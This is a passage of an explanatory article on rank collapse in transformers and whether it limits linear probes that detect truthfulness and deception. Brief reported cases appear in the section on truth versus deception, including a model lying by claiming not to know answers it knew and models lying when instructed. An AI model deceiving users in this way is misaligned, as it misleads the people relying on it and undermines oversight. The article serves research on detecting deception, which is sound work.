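# Does rank collapse undermine linear probes for truthfulness and deception?

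## What are rank collapse and a linear truth probe?

Linear probes are simple classifiers that predict a property of a text, such as whether a statement is true or an answer is deceptive, from the vectors a language model computes as it processes the text. Theoretical work on transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, has found that stacked attention layers push the vectors of different words toward one another. This effect is called rank collapse. If the vectors become alike, a probe may no longer be able to detect the property.

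### The parts of a transformer layer

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector. Each layer in a stack then updates these vectors in turn. A typical model with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers and uses vectors with 4,096 coordinates. The vector for one token at one layer is a token representation, also called a "hidden state" or "activation". The running vector that every layer adds to is the residual stream.

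Each layer has two main steps. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. For the token at position $i$ it computes

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} W x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the representation of token $j$, $W$ is a learned matrix, and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. Attention is therefore a weighted average. Suppose the third token gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the first three tokens, and some coordinate of their transformed vectors has the values 10, 0 and 5. The output at that coordinate is 6. The weights are not fixed in advance: the model computes them afresh for each text, by comparing a "query" vector from token $i$ with a "key" vector from each token $j$. Most models run many such averages side by side in each layer, each with its own weights, and call each one a head.

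The condition $j \le i$ in the sum is the causal mask. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself.

The second step is a feed-forward network (also "multi-layer perceptron" or MLP), a small nonlinear network that transforms each token's vector separately and moves nothing between tokens. Neither step overwrites the old vector. The layer adds each step's output to what was there before, through what engineers call residual or skip connections. Leaving out the details of the heads, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, write the layer as

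$$z_i = x_i + a_i, \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = z_i + f(z_i),$$

with $f$ for the feed-forward network. The last part is layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard length, usually just before each of the two steps. The original version also subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, study the version that only rescales, known as RMSNorm, which many large language models use.

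The worry about rank collapse began with *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021), which proved that stacking attention layers without residual connections or feed-forward networks drives the vectors for all the tokens in a text toward one common vector.

### How to build and score a probe

Building a probe requires labelled texts, a place in the model to read from, a fitting rule and a test. Marks and Tegmark (2023) illustrate all four in *The Geometry of Truth*. Their texts were short statements built from fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", each labelled true or false. They ran every statement through a model from Meta's LLaMA-2 family without changing its weights, and saved the residual stream at one layer and one token.

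They chose where to probe by experiment. They took a prompt ending in a false statement about Chicago and a matching prompt about Toronto, for which the statement is true. They then replaced single vectors in the model's computation on the Chicago prompt with the corresponding vectors from the Toronto prompt, and measured how far each swap moved the model's answer from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". Apart from swaps at the city name and the very end of the prompt, the ones that mattered were at the statement's final word and the punctuation after it. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they chose layer 15 at the punctuation mark.

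Other probes use different tokens. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses the special token that ends the assistant's turn, because it is the same in every example and has little meaning of its own. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) averages the vectors of all the tokens in a response. Pooling means combining many token vectors, or many token scores, into one score for a text.

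Whatever the place, the probe computes

$$s(x) = w^\top x + b.$$

A linear truth probe computes a score $s$ by multiplying each coordinate of the representation $x$ by a weight, summing the results and adding an offset $b$. The logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the score into a probability if needed. The probe takes very little extra compute because the model has already computed $x$ while producing its answer.

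There are two common ways to find $w$. Logistic regression searches for the $w$ and $b$ that give the training labels the highest probability. The difference of class means directly sets $w = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, the average representation of the positive texts minus that of the negative ones. Marks and Tegmark prefer the second method for finding the direction along which a model encodes truth, because some other property of the texts may vary along a direction that overlaps with the truth direction. Logistic regression then tilts $w$ away from that other direction, which improves classification but makes $w$ a less accurate estimate of the truth direction. When the test texts come from the same source as the training texts, Marks and Tegmark correct for the overlap by scoring with $(\mu^+-\mu^-)^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the representations around their class means.

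A probe has to be tested on texts that were not used to fit it. Marks and Tegmark trained on a random 80% of a dataset and tested on the other 20%. They also ran a harder test, on whole datasets about other subjects. Papers on deception usually report AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive text above a random negative one. If two true statements score 5 and 2 and two false ones score 3 and 1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the probe ranks every pair wrongly. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the offset $b$ does not affect it.

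AUROC therefore measures ranking, not performance at any particular threshold. Al Zami and colleagues describe a probe that ranked one set of lies well but flagged none of them at a threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

In December 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues found a linear truth direction without using labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They paired each question with both answers, "Yes" and "No", and searched for a direction that gave the two answers probabilities summing to one, while avoiding the uninformative solution of one half each. This method was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly. In April 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on labelled sentences in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, using a dataset of 6,084 sentences on six topics. They always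 tested it on a topic it had not seen, and its average accuracy was 71% to 83% depending on the model. Later work often groups this classifier with linear probes, but it was a small neural network with three hidden layers. Marks and Tegmark published their work on linear probes in October 2023. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary.

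### Truth and deception are different targets

A truth probe learns to separate true statements from false ones, while a deception probe does the same for honest and deceptive responses. The two labels often agree, but an honest response can be false and a deceptive one can be true.

A false statement can be an honest mistake. *The Geometry of Lies* follows a common definition in which a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, and its "belief" is whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. A model that has learned the wrong capital for a country is therefore not lying when it gives that capital. The labelling rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) likewise exclude ordinary factual and reasoning errors. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) criticises earlier honesty benchmarks for confusing a lack of knowledge with active deception.

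An answer can be deceptive even if every statement in it is true. *AI-LieDar* (2024), a study of truthfulness in AI agents, describes three kinds of deceptive behaviour, of which only falsification contradicts the truth outright. Concealment leaves out material facts, and equivocation dodges the issue. For example, a seller who says that a car passed its last inspection but doesn't mention that it crashed a week later is concealing a material fact without saying anything false.

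Sometimes a lie and an honest reply have identical wording. On one benchmark, Al Zami and colleagues collected every response from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, another Meta model, that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies, because the model had been shown to know the answer, and 112 were honest. A detector that separates them has to use something other than the words of the reply.

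A probe learns to separate its training examples, so its name may not describe what it detects. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) trained a deception probe with logistic regression. According to von Klinski and colleagues, who rebuilt the probe, the same true scientific facts appear twice in the training set, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The "deceptive" half therefore consists of true sentences, and only the preceding instruction marks them as deceptive. Apollo Research tested the probe on more realistic deception and found it decent but imperfect. Its errors included high scores for honest confessions of earlier deception, which suggests that the probe partly detects deception as a topic.

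Role-play makes the labels debatable. If a user asks a model to play a flat-earther and it denies that the Earth is round, Von Klinski and colleagues count the denial as a lie, because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant and could still mislead a user. Marks and Tegmark exclude such cases from their study. They treat a false answer given on request as compliance, which they consider separate from the truth of a plain factual statement.

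### Two matrices

"The vectors become alike" can refer to the rows of either of two matrices. Suppose we have three texts, "Paris is in France" (true), "Lima is in Norway" (false) and "Cairo is in Egypt" (true), and each word is one token. At any given layer, each text has a token matrix with four rows, one per token. The example matrix has three rows, one per text, and each row here is the representation of that text's last token. The probe trains on the example matrix.

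With invented vectors of two coordinates, the two kinds of likeness look like this:

| Text | Tokens alike, texts different | Tokens different, texts alike |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (3,1) (3,1) (3,1) (3,1) | (0,1) (4,0) (1,3) (2,2) |
| Lima is in Norway (false) | (1,3) (1,3) (1,3) (1,3) | (5,1) (0,2) (3,3) (2,2) |
| Cairo is in Egypt (true) | (4,1) (4,1) (4,1) (4,1) | (1,0) (2,5) (4,1) (2,2) |

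In the middle column, every token matrix has collapsed completely, but a probe still works because the rows of the example matrix, (3,1), (1,3) and (4,1), differ. The difference of class means is $w = (3.5, 1) - (1, 3) = (2.5, -2)$, which gives the texts scores of 5.5, −3.5 and 8. In the right-hand column, no token matrix has collapsed, but the three last tokens share the vector (2,2), so every possible $w$ gives the three texts the same score. The middle column shows rank collapse in the strict sense, but only the right-hand column removes the differences between texts that a last-token probe needs.

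With a causal mask, complete rank collapse within each text can also erase the differences between texts. Many models put the same start token before every text, and because the first token attends only to itself, its row is the same in every text. If every other row became exactly equal to that one, the texts would have identical representations. If the rows are not exactly equal, differences between texts can survive.

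### Measuring collapse

The most direct measure of rank collapse is the distance from the average row. Wu and colleagues subtract the average row from every row of a matrix $X$, square all the resulting entries, add them up and take the square root. This distance is zero only when all the rows are identical. It also scales with the length of the vectors, so it helps to divide it by the overall size of the matrix, calculated the same way but without subtracting the average row.

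The other two measures use singular values, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which record how far the rows extend, taken together, along a set of perpendicular directions. The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of singular values above zero. Identical rows all lie along one direction and so have rank one, hence the term "rank collapse". But exact rank is a poor instrument. As Yusupov, Maksimov and colleagues (2025) note in *Token Homogenization under Positional Bias*, it counts a tiny singular value as fully as a large one, and rounding errors can change the count. They use the effective rank instead:

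$$\operatorname{erank}(X) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

This is roughly the number of directions in which the matrix has sizeable singular values. Anisotropy is the largest squared singular value as a share of the sum of all squared singular values, $\sigma_1^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$. It approaches 1 as one direction becomes much larger than the rest.

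The matrix with rows (3,1) and (1,3) has singular values 4 and 2, so $p$ is (2/3, 1/3), the entropy is 0.637 and the effective rank is $e^{0.637} \approx 1.89$. The anisotropy is 16/(16+4) = 0.8. Some papers also square the singular values when computing the entropy, which gives this matrix an effective rank of 1.65, so effective ranks from different papers are not always comparable.

| Rows | Exact rank | Distance from mean row ÷ size | Effective rank | Anisotropy |
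|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 2 | 0.45 | 1.89 | 0.8 |
| (2.01, 1.99) and (1.99, 2.01) | 2 | 0.005 | 1.03 | 0.99998 |
| (2, 2) and (−2, −2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (100, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 0.71 | 1.06 | 0.9999 |

The second matrix has nearly collapsed, but its exact rank is still full. The third is the reverse case. Two vectors that point in opposite directions form a matrix of rank one, which looks fully collapsed on both singular-value measures even though the vectors are very different. Yusupov and colleagues illustrate this with the words "good" and "bad".

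In the fourth matrix the rows are perpendicular, but one is a hundred times longer than the other, so it accounts for almost all of the total squared length. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that if one token's squared length is $c$ times that of all the others combined, the anisotropy is at least $c/(c+1)$, however different the other tokens are from it and from each other.

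## Why does attention make token representations more alike?

Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average, and two averages over the same tokens are usually closer together than the original vectors were. Each layer repeats the averaging. A longer text adds tokens to each average, so any one token counts for less.

### Repeated averaging

Take a text of two tokens whose representations are single numbers, 0 and 1. At each layer, each token gives weight 0.75 to itself and 0.25 to the other, and the network contains nothing but attention. After one layer the values are

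$$0.75 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.25, \qquad 0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0 = 0.75.$$

The gap between them has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The next layer produces 0.375 and 0.625, a gap of 0.25. Every layer halves the gap, so after ten layers it is 1/1024 and both values are very close to 0.5. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares this process to mixing dollops of paint with a brush, where the colours first form swirls and eventually blend into one.

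Both tokens attend to each other in this example, as they do in BERT, an older Google model that processes text in both directions. With the causal mask of most current language models, the first token can attend only to itself, so its value stays at 0. The second token goes from 1 to 0.75, then to 0.5625. The gap shrinks by a quarter per layer instead of a half, so it is still 0.056 after ten layers and takes 25 layers to fall below 1/1024. The second token also converges to the value of the first, instead of both converging to the midpoint.

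### Why pure attention converges so fast

The weights in this example stay the same from layer to layer. A transformer recomputes them from the tokens each time, and Dong and colleagues proved that this can make convergence much faster. They split the token matrix into two parts,

$$X = \mathbf{1}x^\top + R,$$

where every row of $\mathbf{1}x^\top$ is the same vector $x$, and row $i$ of $R$ is the difference between token $i$ and $x$. Let $r$ be the size of $R$. (They measure it by the geometric mean of the largest row sum and the largest column sum of absolute values.) After $L$ layers of attention with $H$ heads each, and no residual connections or feed-forward networks,

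$$r_L \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\; r_0^{\,3^L}, \qquad c = \frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}.$$

Here $d_{qk}$ is the number of coordinates in a query or key vector, and $\beta$ is an upper limit on the size of the learned matrices. For a single layer the bound is $c\,r_0^3$, so each layer cubes the differences between tokens. With $c = 1$ and $r_0 = 0.5$, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than a hundred-millionth after three. Halving the differences at each layer would give 0.0625 after three layers. The decay is called doubly exponential because the exponent $3^L$ itself grows exponentially.

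The cube comes from the way attention computes its weights. Comparing token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key gives a score $s_{ij}$, and the softmax function turns these scores into the attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

Adding the same number to all of token $i$'s scores changes nothing, since it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Leaving out constants, and writing $M$ for the combined query and key matrices, the score is

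$$s_{ij} = x^\top M x + R_i^\top M x + x^\top M R_j + R_i^\top M R_j.$$

The first two terms are the same for every $j$, so they cancel in the softmax. The third term, $x^\top M R_j$, raises or lowers the weight of token $j$ equally for every token that attends to it. Only $R_i^\top M R_j$ can make two tokens distribute their attention differently. Because this term contains $R$ twice, making the differences between tokens ten times smaller makes the differences between their attention patterns about a hundred times smaller.

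If all the attention patterns were identical, every token would compute the same average and the representations would collapse completely in one layer. The differences that remain after a layer come from small differences between patterns (of order $R^2$) acting on the differences between tokens (of order $R$), so they are of order $R^3$. The third term also shrinks as the tokens become more alike, so attention spreads more evenly over the text.

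Adding more heads does not prevent token representations from becoming more alike. Dong and colleagues rewrite a multi-head network as a sum of paths, each passing through one head per layer. For example, two layers with three heads each give nine paths. Another layer multiplies the number of paths, but each path still behaves like a single-head network, and its output collapses doubly exponentially.

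### What the theorem assumes

The bound is informative only if the tokens start fairly close together and the learned matrices are small. With $c = 1$ and $r_0 = 2$, it rises to 8 and then 512, so the tokens could move closer together or further apart. Dong and colleagues state the condition on the matrices as $4\beta H < \sqrt{d_{qk}}$. For 12 heads and 64 coordinates, $\beta$ must be below 1/6.

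"Attention Is Not All You Need" calls this estimate pessimistic, because collapse was much more widespread in its experiments. These used three pre-trained models (BERT, ALBERT and XLNet) with their residual connections removed, run on 32 excerpts from Wikipedia biographies, each 128 tokens long. The token representations within each excerpt rapidly became alike. This supports the theorem for pure attention but is weak evidence about the intact models. Removing the connections also gives the feed-forward networks inputs very unlike those they had in training.

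The proof also requires every token to attend to every other, as Wu and colleagues point out, so it does not cover models with a causal mask. With this mask, attention patterns cannot become identical even if the tokens do, because the first token attends only to itself while the second attends to both. Once these two tokens are nearly alike, and if nothing else separates their scores, the second splits its attention evenly and the gap between them halves at each layer instead of shrinking doubly exponentially.

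For masked attention, Wu and colleagues proved ordinary exponential collapse. It is enough that all tokens can attend to some common token, directly or through intermediaries, and that the learned matrices stay bounded. Their bound on the distance from the average row shrinks per layer by the factor

$$(1-\epsilon^{k})^{1/k},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the smallest weight that any token gives to a token it can attend to, and $k$ is the number of layers that information from the common token needs to reach all the others. With a causal mask, every token attends to the first one directly, so $k = 1$. In the two-token example $\epsilon$ is 0.25 and the factor is 0.75, exactly the rate found above. If each token can attend only to its near neighbours, $k$ is larger. For $k = 2$ and the same $\epsilon$, the factor is 0.97, which guarantees only a much slower collapse.

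### The vector the tokens converge to

Complete collapse within a text does not erase the text. In the version of the two-token example without a mask, the starting values 0 and 1 converge to 0.5, but 0 and 3 converge to 1.5. More generally, the output of a pure attention network with one head per layer is

$$X_L = P_L \cdots P_1\, X\, W_1 \cdots W_L,$$

where each $P$ holds one layer's attention weights and each $W$ is a learned matrix. A product of averaging matrices is another averaging matrix. When all its rows have converged to the same weights $q^\top$, every token has the representation $q^\top X W_1 \cdots W_L$. This is a weighted average of the tokens in that particular text, passed through the learned matrices. Another text will usually have a different average, so the example matrix need not collapse.

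But averaging loses some information. "Lyon is north of Marseille" is true and "Marseille is north of Lyon" is false, but they contain the same words. If attention gave every token equal weight from the first layer on, the two sentences would end up with the same vector.

With a causal mask, the average also favours early tokens. Suppose a text has four tokens, and each spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. The last token's representation is then a mixture of the four original vectors in these proportions:

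| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| 3 | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 0.3% | under 0.01% | under 0.001% |

The first token gains influence because its information can reach the last position by more routes. In a four-token sequence, ten routes lead from token 1 to the last position over three layers, but only one leads there from token 4, whose information must stay there in every layer.

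*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) turns this count of routes into a bound for transformers with residual connections and feed-forward networks. The effect of a small change to input token $i$ on the last token's final representation is at most a constant times a sum over all routes from $i$ to that representation. Each route contributes the product of the attention weights along it, with an extra contribution wherever a residual connection keeps information at the same token. A token with few routes, or with low weights along them, may have almost no influence on the output.

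They call this loss of sensitivity over-squashing, a term from research on graph neural networks, where information from a growing number of nodes is compressed into a fixed-size vector. Over-squashing differs from rank collapse because the final representation can be almost insensitive to a token even if all the rows of the token matrix are different.

Barbero and colleagues also show that, in the limit of infinitely many layers, the last token's output depends only on the first token of the text. If all texts began with the same start token, their outputs would then be the same. The result relies on the strong simplifying assumptions that attention weights are the same in every layer and do not depend on the input, and that normalisation acts as a constant. Under these assumptions, a residual connection amounts to averaging each layer's attention output equally with the old vector. In the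 causal two-token example, the gap then shrinks by an eighth per layer, leaving 1.4% of it after 32 layers. Barbero and colleagues regard the limiting case as degenerate and note that many mechanisms prevent it in practice.

They did find an effect of position in Google's Gemini 1.5. They asked it for either the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero or the first digit of a string of ones beginning with a zero, so the correct answer was always zero. By 300 digits, the model was answering "one" to the last-digit question, while the first-digit question was considerably easier. This fits the count of routes, but the model's answers cannot show where in the model the information was lost.

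### Attention spreads out over longer texts

Both depth and text length cause averaging. Even in a single layer, attention has more tokens to cover as the text grows, and softmax gives each of them a weight above zero.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved a limit on how well a head can stay focused. Suppose all the scores in a row lie between $m$ and $M$, and let $\delta = M - m$ be their spread. The top of the softmax fraction is at most $e^{M/\theta}$, and each of the $n$ terms in the bottom is at least $e^{m/\theta}$. No token can therefore have a weight above

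$$\frac{e^{\delta/\theta}}{n}.$$

The temperature $\theta$, normally 1, divides all the scores before softmax. If the spread stays bounded, every weight falls toward zero as the text grows, which Veličković and colleagues call dispersion. They also show that the spread must stay bounded in any transformer with a finite vocabulary, because there are only finitely many input vectors, continuous layers keep the vectors within a bounded region, and averaging cannot take them out of it.

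How soon dispersion matters depends on the head. Veličković and colleagues ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, and found an average spread of 5.69. Since $e^{5.69}$ is about 296, a head with that spread can give any one token at most 7% of its attention in a text of 4,000 tokens, and at most 0.3% in a text of 100,000. For the largest spread, 14.78, the limit falls below 100% only when the text reaches 2.6 million tokens. Dispersion can thus restrict typical heads at ordinary lengths while barely affecting the sharpest ones. These figures come from a single file, and other texts may produce larger spreads.

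Dispersion also appears in a model small enough to inspect directly. Veličković and colleagues trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It focused sharply on the right item at those sizes, but its attention gradually became almost uniform as they kept doubling the size of the set.

### When two long texts become indistinguishable

If each token has little weight in a long text, adding one more changes the average very little. Barbero and colleagues used this to prove that different texts can end up with nearly the same representation, which they call representational collapse. They compare a text ending in some token $a$ with the same text with a second $a$ added at the end. As the shared part grows, the final representations of the last token in the two texts become arbitrarily close.

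The proof goes through the network one layer at a time, with the number of layers fixed. Both texts end in the same token, so the residual connection adds the same vector in both. The attention patterns over the shared part converge, and the weight on the extra token goes to zero, so the attention outputs converge too. The feed-forward network then turns nearly equal inputs into nearly equal outputs, which go into the next layer. Because the proof covers residual connections and feed-forward networks, the theorem applies to complete transformers, unlike the pure-attention theorem.

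For example, suppose a text consists of $m$ ones followed by one or two zeros, and the last token attends equally to every token. Its attention output is $m/(m+1)$ with one zero and $m/(m+2)$ with two zeros. These are 0.909 and 0.833 for $m = 10$, but 0.9995 and 0.9990 for $m = 2{,}000$.

In exact arithmetic the two outputs always differ, but language models usually compute with limited precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the numbers just below 1 are 1/256 apart, so 0.9995 and 0.9990 both round to 1. If rounding makes the final representations equal, the model cannot respond differently to the two texts.

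Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B. They gave it two strings of ones, one a digit longer than the other, and asked it to count the ones in each. At about 50 digits, the difference between the final representations was close to the limit of machine precision. When the strings consisted of random digits followed by one or two ones, the difference kept shrinking, but more slowly. In a copying task, putting a comma after every third digit kept the representations well separated.

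The theorem applies only to pairs of texts that end in the same token. If the final tokens differed, the residual connection would carry that difference forward without averaging it away, and the proof would fail. The theorem also assumes that the effect of positional encodings, which mark each token's place in the text, fades with distance. Without that assumption, the attention patterns need not converge. Barbero and colleagues give an example in which one text's attention scores alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 and the other's alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. The total absolute difference between the two sets of attention weights stays at 0.92, out of a possible 2, at every length.

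Length by itself also doesn't make texts with different contents alike. Under even attention, a text of ones averages 1 and a text of half ones and half zeros averages 0.5, whether they contain ten tokens or ten thousand. But length can shrink the difference between two texts if the part that differs stays small while the shared text around it grows. This could happen to a short instruction to lie followed by a long document, although the instruction's early position also gives it many routes to the last token.

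### Collapse in a single layer

*Mind the Gap* (Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, 2024) found that a long context can also make the tokens of one text more alike within a single attention layer. The paper calls this rank collapse in width, where width means context length. Its model has random weights, as at the start of training, and its $T$ input tokens are perpendicular vectors of equal length. The attention matrix is then a matrix with $1/T$ in every position plus a random remainder. As $T$ grows, its largest singular value approaches 1 while the second largest shrinks like $2\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, where $\sigma$ depends on the scale of the query and key weights.

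The uniform part gives every token the same vector, and Nait Saada and colleagues prove that this part comes to dominate. They show that the stable rank (the reciprocal of anisotropy) of the matrix of inner products between tokens falls to 1 as $T$ grows. However, this matrix's singular values are the squares of the token matrix's, so the dominant direction looks stronger than it does in the token matrix.

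The token matrix itself collapses only partially, so the tokens become more alike but not identical. The component along each of the other directions becomes small, but there are about $T$ of these directions, so together they keep a fixed share of the total squared size. Under the same assumptions, the cosine similarity between two output tokens, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, is about $1/(1+\sigma^2)$.

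Tokens that already have something in common can collapse completely. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies tokens where every pair has the same positive cosine similarity $\rho$. Averaging many of them preserves the part they share and cancels out the rest. Without residual connections, the similarity after a single layer approaches 1 as the context grows, unless the model sharpens its attention to compensate. With a residual connection of normal strength and vectors of length 1, a similarity of 0.5 rises to 0.8 instead of 1.

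### How much sharper must attention become?

A model can counter dispersion by multiplying its scores by a factor $\beta_n$ that grows with the context length $n$, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature. In the setting of Chen and colleagues, a token's score is $\beta_n$ with itself and $\rho\beta_n$ with every other token. If $\beta_n = \gamma \log n$, the token's own term in the softmax is $n^\gamma$, and the other terms add up to about $n^{1+\gamma\rho}$. If $\gamma$ is below $1/(1-\rho)$, the other terms have the larger sum and the tokens collapse. Above that threshold, each token attends only to itself, so attention moves no information. Useful mixing therefore needs $\gamma$ to be close to the threshold, which means $\beta_n$ must grow like $\log n$.

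Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, derive a different law for models with random starting weights, whose scores follow a bell curve. The highest of $n$ such scores rises as $n$ grows, which already helps one token stand out, so a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ is enough. The tokens collapse if the factor is too small. If it is too large, each token attends to only a few arbitrary others, which makes training unstable. They started 60-layer BERT-style models in both regimes and trained them on simple stories, but the models failed to learn in either case.

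In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) place the keys at random on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. As the context grows, more keys land very close to the query, and attention has to become sharper to separate them. The critical factor is now $n^{2/(d-1)}$. If the context becomes a thousand times longer, the factor has to grow a thousandfold in three dimensions but only by about 11% in 128 dimensions. Bruno and colleagues see no contradiction between the laws, because each describes a different arrangement of scores.

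Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, bring these cases together with a rule that works for any set of scores. Let $N(t)$ be the number of tokens whose score is within $t$ of the highest, including the highest itself. The critical factor is

$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\log N(t)}{t}.$$

A token whose score is $t$ below the highest has $e^{-\beta t}$ times the top token's weight. Together, $N(t)$ such tokens can therefore outweigh the top token unless $\beta$ is above roughly $\log N(t)/t$. If the other 999 tokens in a text of 1,000 all score 1 below the top token, this threshold is about 6.9. If they score 2 below, it is half that.

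Hayase and Karakida found that real models do not follow a single law either. They ran Alibaba's Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than its 8,192-token training window. It predicted text best when the factor grew like $\log n$ to a power between 2 and 2.5, although its built-in rule uses a power of 1. They also trained a 124-million-parameter model that learned a separate factor for each position, and these factors grew like $\log n$ to a power of 0.4 to 0.5.

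Developers already use such corrections. YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, uses a factor that grows like $(\log n)^2$. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model for tabular data, also uses temperature scaling to keep attention from flattening over long inputs. How strongly a given head averages therefore depends on the gaps between its scores and any correction its developers have built in, as well as on context length.

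### How the two kinds of collapse are related

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) traces rank collapse and representational collapse to the same cause, over-mixing, in which attention averages tokens so much that their differences fade. The paper associates rank collapse with depth and representational collapse with context length. It also proves that rank collapse implies representational collapse. If the distance of the token matrix from its average row is less than $\Delta/2$, then each of its last two rows is within $\Delta/2$ of that average, so the two rows are less than $\Delta$ apart.

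This compares two tokens of one text, while representational collapse concerns two texts. Because of the causal mask, the first $a$ in a text that ends in $a\,a$ cannot attend to the second, so its representation is the same as if the text had ended there. The last two rows of the longer text's token matrix are therefore the final representations of the two texts that the theorem compares.

The final tokens of a text can have identical representations even when the token matrix as a whole has not collapsed. For example, a matrix with rows (5,0), (0,5), (2,2) and (2,2) has two identical final rows, but its distance from a matrix in which every row is the average row is about 5.

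The implication also does not hold for every pair of texts. Two texts can each collapse completely and still end in different vectors, as the statements about Paris and Lima did in the earlier example.

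## Which parts of a transformer counteract collapse?

Real transformers combine attention with residual connections, feed-forward networks and normalisation, and training determines how strongly each head mixes the tokens. Residual connections slow collapse the most. The other parts help under some conditions, but none of them rules it out.

### Residual connections

In the two-token example without a mask, one layer of attention turned 0 and 1 into 0.25 and 0.75, halving the gap. A residual connection adds these outputs to the old values instead of replacing them:

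$$0 + 0.25 = 0.25, \qquad 1 + 0.75 = 1.75.$$

The gap has grown from 1 to 1.5, but the average has doubled from 0.5 to 1, so the gap relative to the average is 75% of what it was. After ten layers the values are about 483 and 541, and the relative gap is 5.6% of its starting size. The tokens still converge, but more slowly than without the residual connection, where the relative gap would be 0.1% of its starting size.

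How slowly depends on the size of what attention adds. If the layer multiplies the attention output by a number $w$ before adding it, the relative gap changes at each layer by the factor

$$\frac{1 + 0.5\,w}{1 + w}.$$

With $w = 1$ this is 0.75. With $w = 0$ it is 1, and the tokens never converge. With $w = -0.5$ it is 1.5, so the tokens move apart. The learned matrix $W$ in the attention formula can have the same effect as $w$, so the architecture alone does not determine the rate.

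Dong and colleagues proved a general version of the case $w = 0$. In a network of attention layers with residual connections, infinitely many weight settings keep the tokens at least as far apart as they started, at any depth. Such a network can therefore avoid collapse, but the proof doesn't show that a trained one will. They left a tight lower bound as an open problem.

Dong and colleagues explain the benefit of residual connections by counting paths through the heads. These connections let a path skip a layer, so two layers with three heads each have 16 paths (nine through two heads, six through one and one through none) instead of nine. Long paths still collapse, but short ones carry differences between tokens forward. To test this, they trained six-layer models on three small tasks (memorising random labels, sorting letters and finding the outermost points of a set), then ran them using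 only paths of a given length. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65, while long paths did little better than guessing. The path through no heads was useless too, probably because it carries no information from other tokens.

This last result matters for a probe that reads, say, the full stop at the end of each statement. The residual connection preserves the full stop's initial vector, which is the same in every text apart from any position encoding. Any other difference between texts at that token must come through attention. A network that never mixed tokens would have no rank collapse, but its final full stops would give a probe no information about what the statements said.

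When Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the token representations collapsed rapidly, even with the feed-forward networks still in place. The intact models did not collapse. Dong and colleagues expect that models retrained without skip connections would collapse more slowly.

### Scaling what each layer adds

Residual connections are less effective at counteracting collapse in very deep networks with random weights, such as models at the start of training. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) studied this case, assuming for simplicity that every token attends equally to all tokens.

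Each token's vector is the average of all the tokens' vectors plus the token's own deviation from that average. Uniform attention gives every token the same output, a randomly transformed copy of the average. Adding this output to each token's vector doubles the expected squared length of the part the tokens share but leaves their deviations unchanged, so the tokens become more alike only relative to their length.

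Let $\alpha$ be a factor that multiplies the attention output before the layer adds it. If the $n$ tokens start out perpendicular and equally long, the formulas of Noci and colleagues imply that their average cosine similarity after $L$ layers is

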